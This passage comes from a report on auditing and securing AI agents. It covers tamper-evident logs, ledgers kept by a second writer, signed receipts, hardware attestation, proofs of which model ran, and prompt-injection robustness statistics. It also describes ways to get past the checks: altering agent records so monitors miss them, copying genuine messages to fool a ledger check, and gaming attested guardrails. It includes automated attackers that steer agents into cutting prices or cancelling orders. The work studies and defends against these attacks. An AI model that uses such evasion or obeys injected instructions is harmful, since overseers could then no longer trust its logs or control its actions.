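Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that reads a company's documents, had a more serious gap. When a user asked it to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file for that user. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security-training company Pistachio, reports that its employee Zack Korman found a way around this in July 2025. If a user asked Copilot not to link to the file, it still returned the summary, but the log entry was empty, as heise online's *AI assistant* also reports. An employee could have read confidential files without a record before leaving for a competitor.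 Korman noticed the problem while testing something else, so it could also happen by accident.

Korman reported the fault on July 4, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17. Microsoft rated the fault "important" but said it had no plans to inform customers, whose earlier logs might be incomplete. According to Korman, another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year before. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap as missing details about files stored in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service. By design, the log records Copilot's reading of a file as a Copilot interaction and not as an ordinary file access, so a customer comparing the two kinds of entry would have found no contradiction. A hash chain over the log would not have exposed the fault, because it would have preserved the empty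 entries as they were written.

### What readers miss

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without outside help. They used records from five harnesses that had worked on fourteen coding tasks. Three language models and a panel of volunteers had to name the fault the agent had addressed and, separately, say whether anyone had altered the record. Each altered copy had one message or tool result removed, changed or added. The researchers refined their alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one, so the results concern careful tampering.

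| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called unaltered records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Claude performed best overall but still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records. Naming the fault is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a record has been altered, partly because the model can often identify the fault without the record. Claude did so in 64% of runs when it had only the failing test's output and the final code change.

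Missing material was especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with the invented sentence, while DeepSeek rejected 11 of them, the same share as for faithful records. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence each time as the agent's own report.

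The models also overestimated how many of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Each had to mark which quotations did. Compared with a mechanical check of the quotations' sources, Claude overstated the share by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. An operator who uses a model to review an agent's logs should therefore not rely on the model's confidence that the logs support its findings.

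### Adding a second writer

A party outside the harness can also keep its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues recorded actions at the two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and the agent's sandbox logged every process and file change. Both wrote to an append-only ledger that the harness couldn't alter.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record, without having to judge whether any message is plausible. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any message that appears only in the record. The program needs a short rule for each harness's file format, to split the files into messages, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself.

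| Runs | Alterations caught | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result for GPT-5.5 on three harnesses is the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the runs. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the records. Without these, the program would have wrongly flagged 37 unaltered records instead of one. A company with a new harness can expect to spend some time on its list of exemptions. The figure of 52 also depends on a correction made afterwards, because the original scoring script couldn't read one harness's database export properly and missed five omissions.

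"Wrongly flagged" counts only messages that the program classified as invented or changed. The program also correctly reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. When Dai and colleagues compared unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, the program flagged all 199, so it wasn't simply too lenient to raise alarms.

In another test, a model received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and tried to add one false passage to each of 100 records without getting caught. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine message from elsewhere in the record, and all passed because the program checked only whether the message had ever occurred. A one-line change then allowed the record to use each message in the ledger only once, except for tool results. With this change, the program caught all 50 attempts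 in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

A harness might instead falsify both what the model sees and what the log records. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The false result also appeared in the proxy's log because the harness had sent it to the model. The sandbox had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. This record exposed all 11 falsifications without flagging any of 14 unaltered runs.

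The proxy added only about a millisecond per call. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, although the prototype used 2.78 times as much because it stored many repeated snapshots.

### Who controls the second writer

In these tests, the operator ran the sandbox and owned the ledger's database, so the operator could have deleted or rewritten the ledger. Dai and colleagues accept that, without a copy outside the operator's control, the ledger only checks whether the harness is consistent. This is useful to a company that wants to check its own software, but it gives little assurance to outsiders who don't trust the company.

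The provider that serves the model can hold the outside copy of the model's traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The copies also show only what the model received and wrote, so they would include any false information the harness gave the model, and they can't show what happened in the sandbox.

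The ledger is incomplete even when everyone is honest. A run's last tool result never goes back to the model, so the ledger holds its exit code but not its text. One of the two alterations missed in the main test changed such a result. The comparison also ignores the prompts that a harness writes. All the tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, on machines where the sandbox could observe every process. When an agent pays an invoice, the payment happens at the bank, and a local exit code shows at most that the request went out.

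The bank is therefore the natural second party to log a payment. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which every service an agent calls issues a signed receipt. The agent's access token contains the owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token and records the outcome with hashes of the request and response. It then encrypts the record for the owner, signs it and adds it to a public Merkle-tree log. The owner later finds the receipts and decrypts them. Neither the agent nor the operator hosting it can forge a receipt, because neither holds the service's signing key.

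*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts signed by the harness, the program that executes the model's tool calls. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt to support a false claim that it searched a mailbox. A receipt is weaker evidence when the harness signs it, though, because the harness could sign a false one and the receipt wouldn't reveal it.

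Sello has limits too, which Figuera acknowledges. A service can collude with the operator. A service that hasn't adopted the protocol leaves no receipt, and services currently have no reason to adopt it. The protocol mainly protects an agent's owner from the operator, so a regulator investigating the owner would need the owner's help to decrypt the receipts. Banks already keep their own payment records, so for invoices it may be enough to compare the harness's log with the bank statement. An agent's actions inside the company's own systems rarely have an independent record like this.

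### Deleting private data from a permanent log

A detailed log of an agent that reads email will contain other people's private messages, and a second log writer will keep another copy of them. Some laws may require the company to delete this data after some time or at a person's request, while others require it to keep records. If the log is a hash chain, the company can't delete an entry without breaking the chain.

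Designers usually resolve this by storing an encrypted copy of the content separately. The permanent entry holds a hash of the content and basic facts such as the time and the decision. In Kodathala's gateway, a cleaning process erases encrypted content after a set period and logs the erasure as a new entry. The chain still passes verification because its hashes never covered the encrypted copy. *Mandato* similarly replaces sensitive arguments with hashes, so the company can reveal a value later and prove it is the original.

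A plain hash is weak protection for something as predictable as an account number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The logger has to mix in a secret random value before hashing, and delete that value when it deletes the content.

Encryption also lets a company show an auditor part of a log. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The recorder derives these keys from a shared key for each batch of events, and the batch keys from one master secret. This saves storage but complicates deletion, because a company that destroys an event's key can compute it again if it still has the batch key or the master secret. An auditor who obtains the batch key through a court order can read the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that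 destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law.

Brömme suggests giving individual checkpoints only to high-impact events, such as payments and approvals, and grouping routine messages into periodic batches. This limits how much sensitive material the company handles as evidence. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as routine, and the email that misled the agent may well have looked routine when it arrived.

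Deletion also limits what an auditor can check. If the company erases the account number from the invoice payment, the auditor can no longer determine from the log whether the payment followed the payee rule, just as if nobody had recorded the number. The permanent entry can still show that the monitor approved the payee at the time.

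## Proving to an outsider what was run

An auditor who checks a company's log against a checkpoint still has to trust the company about which program wrote the log. Suppose the invoice money went to an attacker's account, and the company's insurer will pay only if the agent was running the payee check that the contract requires. The company can usually offer only its logs as proof. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the log is the level of proof available in production, and Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts AI models, doesn't log model calls unless the customer turns logging on.

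The insurer might want proof of several different things:

| What the insurer asks | Technique | What the technique shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did this program run? | Hardware attestation | The hardware platform's key signed a hash of the program |
| Did the payee check apply to this response? | Attestation of a program that contains the check | That program produced this response to this request |
| Did the promised model write the tool call? | Cryptographic proof of inference | A model with a published fingerprint turns this prompt into this text |
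| Does the service generally use the promised model? | Statistical tests | Its answers to test prompts resemble that model's answers |
| Did the payment reach the bank? | Receipt signed by the bank | The holder of the bank's key recorded this request and its outcome |

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call the property behind the first three rows computational integrity, the assurance that Output = Program(Input). They distinguish it from data integrity, the assurance that the program fetched its data from a particular source. Neither property guarantees that the data is true. A company could prove that its agent read an account number from an email in a genuine mailbox and ran the right program on it, but the email could still be forged.

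### How hardware attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement, usually rooted in hardware, that identifies which program ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's other software and from its operator. The isolated area is called an enclave.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to show users that an agent's developer really runs an advertised guardrail, a program that screens the agent's responses or tool calls. The developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's private instructions. The procedure has four steps:

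1. **Measure.** The developer places the open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program f and loads f into an enclave. The platform computes m, a hash of f's code.
2. **Run.** The wrapper loads the private agent as a secret input. It then passes the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls if there are any, through the guardrail.
3. **Sign.** When the agent answers request x with response r, the wrapper computes d = H(x, r). The platform puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the developer cannot read.
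4. **Verify.** The user checks the signature against the platform's published certificate, hashes the open-source f to see whether the result equals m, and hashes x and r to see whether the result equals d.

If m matches, the user knows which program ran. That program's public code computes d from the actual request and response, so a matching d shows that both belong to that run. The signature prevents the developer from forging the document.

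Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. When they tampered with it, verification failed in all 10 trials that changed a line of the guardrail, all 100 that changed a byte of the document, and all 100 that changed the response. Any change to hashed or signed data should make verification fail, so the trials mainly confirm that the implementation works.

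Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. A typical response on one set of test prompts took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.05. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and the user could verify a document in 5 milliseconds. The server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of about 1 cent, or 18.5 times as much, because the guardrail's whole runtime has to fit in the enclave's memory. The increase is roughly $130 a month, which is small for a company whose agent pays invoices.

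### Proof of a guardrail is not proof of safety

In the same experiments, the content guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed nearly half of the unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also experiment with it in private until some harmful response gets through. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice and presents a valid proof with it.

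Attestation is more useful when the guardrail is a structural policy, such as the payee rule, than when it is a model. With a structural policy, the insurer can read the code, work out which payments it blocks, and then verify that this code ran. With a model, the insurer learns only that the model produced a judgment.

The measurement m does not cover the developer's agent, so an agent that can execute commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail after the platform has measured the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to add only prompts, not executable code. A company whose agent needs its own code would have to include that code in the public wrapper.

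Each document also covers only one response, so a company could run the guarded agent for some payments and an unguarded one for others, then show the insurer only the valid documents. To detect this, the insurer would need a document for every payment on the bank statement.

### What trusted hardware rests on

Users in this scheme still have to trust whoever holds the platform's signing key. In Jin and colleagues' system, that is Amazon, which must measure the code correctly and protect the key. They consider this reasonable because the developer already rents Amazon's servers, so users don't have to trust another auditor.

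Enclaves are vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the server. In 2025, academic researchers defeated protections that enclaves depend on by placing inexpensive devices between the processors and memory of Intel and AMD servers. Some of them extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker sign a document for a program that never ran in an enclave. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were out of scope for these products. Nvidia's confidential-computing whitepaper for its H100 chip also lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope, according to noze.

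How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. A developer who rents an enclave from Amazon can't easily attach a device to it, but a company that runs its agent on its own servers can, and that company is the one the insurer doesn't want to have to trust. Its attestation is much weaker evidence unless someone else controls access to the building.

Attestation also covers only what runs inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues' agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and their guardrail called Llama Guard the same way. The wrapper's public code shows which service it calls and can check that the connection is genuine, but it can't show which model the service ran.

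### Testing which model answered

According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a user might get the wrong model because a routing service substitutes a cheaper one or because an attacker tampers with the text on its way to the user. Documentation doesn't help because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model card (a developer's description of a model) has no cryptographic link to the model that a service runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to identify models from single-token answers, cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

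The least demanding check is to send the service test prompts and compare its answers with the promised model's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the distribution of answers to each prompt and combines the results into one statistical test. If the service fails the test, the method then estimates which model it used instead, and for what share of requests.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many prompts an auditor needs. Suppose the service sends a share ε of requests to a substitute, and the substitute's answer gives it away with probability q. A single prompt exposes the substitution with probability εq, so m prompts all miss it with probability (1 − εq)^m, or about e^(−εqm). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs about

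m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

prompts. The paper applied this to a small Qwen3 model whose weights had been rounded from 16 bits to 4, which makes a model cheaper to run. With a prompt that allowed widely varying answers, q was 0.42. An auditor would then need about 72 prompts for a 95% chance of catching a service that used the rounded model for one request in ten. With a prompt that left little room for variation, q was only 0.06, too close to the test's false-alarm rate of about 5% to be useful.

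These tests work well when the models differ a lot. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts. It also cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. A service might recognise the test prompts and send only those to the promised model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) includes such adaptive routing among the deviations an auditor has to consider. Even a perfect result describes only the service's general behaviour, so it can't show which model wrote the tool call that paid the attacker.

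### Running the request again

An auditor who has the model's weights can rerun the disputed request, but even a correct rerun may give a different answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the arithmetic in ordinary inference rounds differently depending on the software, the order of additions and which other requests the computer is processing. A tiny rounding difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), which may change every later token.

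Auditors can allow for this by comparing numbers inside the computation instead of the final text. In one such method, TOPLOC, the provider stores hashes of selected intermediate values, and a verifier who has the model checks them approximately. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reruns requests at higher numerical precision inside an enclave and measures how far the service's output probabilities are from the reference. Its experiments include a provider that substitutes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the 70-billion-parameter one. Because the reruns take place in an enclave, the auditor again depends on the hardware.

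*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids a full rerun. The provider commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree, the structure that also lets an auditor check a single log entry. It then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network, and the client checks the arithmetic there. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, and the provider had to send about 3.4 megabytes of data. According to the paper, zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves the whole computation, needs 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The spot check is much faster, but it can miss an error on a path that the provider didn't reveal.

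### Proving the whole computation

A cryptographic proof of inference covers every step and doesn't require the verifier to have the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights W without listing them. For a prompt x, a random seed r and a reply y, it then proves that

y = F(W, x, r),

where F is the exact computation that the model performs. The proof is "zero-knowledge" if it also reveals nothing about W, which matters to a company that keeps its weights secret.

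F has to give exactly one result for each input, so these systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's system, Sable, and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026, do this for models of a size that companies actually use. Solberg compares them with zkLLM:

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion |
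| Tokens processed | 2,048 | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time | 803 seconds | 223 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system ran on one graphics processor, but the types differed. Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, which Solberg attributes partly to newer hardware. The proof in the table cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices, and one for 16,384 tokens cost 28 cents. Proving is still far slower than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times the computing time for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

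Software and hardware make a large difference. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used another proving system, DeepProve, on 32 processor threads. DeepProve took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only 16 tokens of context.

If the agent makes ten model calls of 4,096 tokens to handle an invoice, proving them all with Sable would take about 15 minutes and cost 64 cents. That is too slow to do before each payment, but cheap enough to do when a payment is disputed. F always gives the same result for the same input, so the provider could create the proofs afterwards, as long as it had served the whole-number version of the model and kept the prompts and seeds.

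Providers may hesitate to serve that version, because it is slightly less accurate. Sable's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions in a text benchmark. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 81.8% instead of 83.2%. FlashProve's most likely token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply ends, while a FlashProve proof by default checks only the first token after the prompt. An account number usually takes several tokens, so for a payment the provider would have to use an optional setting that checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply as valid if someone has cut it short, but it hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes, compared with 135 for Sable's. Solberg estimates that proofs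 like Sable's would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, and recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

A valid proof would not have helped the company recognise the forged invoice. The promised model read the email and wrote the transfer to the attacker's account, so the proof for the attacked run would pass. The proof also covers only the text of the tool call, so it would pass even if the harness had sent the bank something else.

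### Receipts from the service that acted

The insurer needs evidence from the bank that the payment reached it, such as a signed receipt under Figuera's Sello protocol. Issuing a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds. The agent's owner can check one in about 0.28 milliseconds, or a day's 100,000 receipts in about half a minute.

A receipt shows that a call happened, but an empty log is hard to interpret, because the agent may have been idle or may have used services that don't issue receipts. Figuera suggests that designated services could issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that missing receipts would be noticeable, but he hasn't worked out how to do this.

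The public log can also withhold receipts. If it returns only ten of twenty receipts, it can prove that those ten are genuine, but the owner won't know that the others exist. To rule this out, the owner can download the entire log or have services send each receipt to several independent logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would at least make it accountable for an omission.

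Checking a single receipt won't reveal that the bank colluded with the agent's operator. But if the payment should also have involved an accounting service and the supplier's invoicing system, it would be suspicious if their receipts were missing. Sello therefore works best when an action involves several services that have no reason to help each other lie. As of May 2026, no service had adopted it.

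### Certificates that cover a whole run

The insurer might prefer one document that connects the permission, the payment and the log. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose such a certificate. Each run has a contract C, which states whom the agent acts for, what it may do and until when. The certificate combines C with the trace T and a replay context R, which holds the software versions and the inputs that someone would need to repeat the run. A program issues the certificate only if five conditions hold:

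- A gateway opened the run under a contract that was valid at the time.
- The gateway approved every action that had an outside effect, and the approval covered that type of action.
- Nothing that followed from a refused request had an effect.
- The log's hashes, signatures and order are intact.
- The versions and inputs in each log entry match R.

Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often a certificate can be wrong. The probability that an attacker obtains a valid certificate for a run that broke one of the system's guarantees is at most

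negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The term negl(λ) is the chance of forging a signature or breaking a hash, which is negligible with strong keys. The other three terms are the chances that an effect never entered the trace, that the run used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran out of order. These three depend on how well the company runs its systems, and Rhodes and Kang don't measure them. If one run in a thousand includes a payment that the log misses, better cryptography can't bring the limit below 0.1%.

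They do show how to make unlogged effects less likely. One component holds all the credentials for outside actions and must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. If no credential leaks, every payment then has an earlier log entry. Kodathala's advice to keep passwords and API keys on the gateway follows the same reasoning.

The theorem assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's signing key. An insurer should examine this assumption, because the company may hold both keys and could then sign a certificate for a false record. To reduce this risk, an outside party could operate the recorder, or the company could run both components in attested enclaves.

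In tests with a prototype, the certificate system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That was 65.9% of a run that took only 4.1 milliseconds, but 4.4% of a batch of 50 parallel calls, and it would be barely noticeable next to a model that takes seconds to respond. In 10,000 trials of each attack, the prototype rejected every altered trace and every action without gateway approval. Rhodes and Kang note that its design guarantees these rejections. An action that bypassed both the gateway and the log would leave no record for the prototype to check.

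They also caution that an action can be "valid under contract" and still be unsafe. If the contract lets the agent make payments without restricting the payee, the transfer to the attacker gets a valid certificate. The insurer therefore has to read the contract as well as check the signature.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that issues a certificate for each action, and focuses on agents that run on many different platforms. The system decides whether an action may proceed, opens a record for it, notes the assumptions behind it, waits for approval if necessary and records the outcome. A blocked payment also gets a certificate, so the company can show that the payment didn't go through. Each certificate also states whether the destination is public and whether the agent used a company account or a personal one.

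Wang tested the system on 96 traces from four kinds of platform. It chose the expected response, such as allowing the action or requiring approval, every time, while a set of fixed rules did so 58.3% of the time. The benchmark is Wang's own and remains private, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would do elsewhere. The system took 0.35 milliseconds on average. Removing the part that protects the integrity of the records left the decisions unchanged but cut the share of actions with complete proof from 100% to 70.8%, so good decisions in a test don't show that a company could later prove them.

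The certificates contained only 51.6% of the receipts that the platforms should ideally have supplied, because some platforms report an action only after it has happened. Wang's certificates show this by classifying each approval. In one class, the system could hold the action until a person decided. In another, "observe only", the system received the report after the action and could not have stopped it. The insurer should check an approval's class before accepting it as evidence of control, since a payment in either class can have a complete and correctly signed certificate.

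## Securing the model behind the agent

Model security is meant to make the model less likely to obey a forged email. A signed certificate doesn't do this, though it can show what happened to a payment. To secure the model, developers train it to ignore instructions hidden in what it reads, and filter that material. They also protect the training data and weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) from attackers, and test the model before release.

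### Training against an automated attacker

To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer needs many attacks. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, write good ones but can't write enough. OpenAI therefore trained a model solely to attack other models, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes.

GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it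 releases.

In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

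GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against these attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The forged invoice is an indirect injection because it reaches the model through a tool. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times the direct rate. The indirect figure is more relevant to a company whose agent reads strangers' email.

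A model can also look robust because it refuses more work. OpenAI checked for this and found that general abilities hadn't suffered.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic runs "prompt injection probes" in many of its products. A probe inspects a tool's result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. "Auto mode", now the default permission setting in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probe and the classifier.

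The tool-call classifier is a monitor with a decision point, so a success rate measured with auto mode on reflects both the model and the monitor. A company that connects the same model to its own harness may have neither filter, so the published rate may not apply to its agent.

Another filter makes the published figures harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. When one blocks a request, an older model can answer instead, which for cybersecurity is Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker may therefore face a different model from the one the company chose for its agent.

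### How often current models follow an injection

Developers publish the results of injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The main results for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's card, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's (2026) September card. Shade is an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test and model | Attempts per scenario | Attacks | Safeguards | Result |
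|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 | 1 to 15 | Fixed set from earlier competitions | Misuse classifiers only | 0.1% chance of a success in 1 attempt, 1.0% in 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 15 | Fixed set from earlier competitions | On | 8.5% chance of a success in 15 attempts |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 | Shade, trained on the test scenarios | Probes on | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
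| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 | Stronger Shade, trained for longer | Probes on | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Fable 5.1 | 200 | Shade, optimised on the test scenarios | Probes on | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use, Fable 5.1 | 10 | Attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 | Auto mode on | No successes in 110 scenarios |

The Gray Swan benchmark is the closest of these to an independent test. Gray Swan created it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked across many models. They are designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. The attacks are fixed, so nobody adapts them to the model under test.

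Within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it coded and 0.0% when it used tools. The tool-use result is the most relevant to an agent that pays invoices through tool calls. It is very good, and suggests that the 28.9% that Kekatos and colleagues counted for GPT-4o is a poor guide to today's best models.

The two developers used nearly the same set of attacks, and Fable 5.1 did better than Astra with fewer safeguards. Other comparisons between developers are harder. VentureBeat noted in June 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on one type of connection, while Anthropic gave attack success rates for several environments.

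In Anthropic's comparison, the most robust model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. The security company PromptArmor describes its own *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model withstood the other benchmarks, either because it is robust or because their attacks are out of date. PromptArmor also has a reason to emphasise that its attacks work, because it sells security.

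*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe successors to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The figures for the older models may not apply to their successors, because a new version can be less robust in some environments.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

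1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the first coding test, with probes on, p was 0.0205. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.9795¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Independence here means that every attempt has the same 2.05% chance, regardless of the scenario or earlier attempts.

The test results show that this assumption is wrong. For 200 attempts on a scenario, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the attacker should have broken into about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It broke into 18, and the other 22 withstood all 200 attempts. The formula also overestimated the risk on the Gray Swan benchmark, though by less. Single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time, which implies a 5.8% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 4.8%.

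The effect is even clearer in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attack on the model in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the first 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

The 87% is an average, so it is a poor forecast for any particular company. If the company's payment workflow resembles a scenario that withstood every attempt, the real chance may be close to zero, but if it resembles a weak one, the attacker may need only a few emails. The company would have to test its own workflow to find out.

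Agents' failures are not independent across companies either. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading those emails all use the same model in the same way, they will tend to fail together.

### When attackers adapt

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on how stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences. The two coding tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the attacker matters. Both used the same model, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts and probes. Gray Swan only trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose from 2.05% to 12.80%.

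The ranking of the models also changed with the stronger attacker. Without probes, the first attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer who chose Opus 5 based on the first test would have chosen the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8, an older model that answers requests diverted by the cybersecurity classifier. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, the classifier diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but users get answers from both models, so the classifier increased their exposure to these attacks while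 guarding against a different danger. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also considers the stronger test more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know how the target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to read 12.80% as a forecast. But an attacker who targets a popular product can buy a copy and practise on it, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine before attacking the real one.

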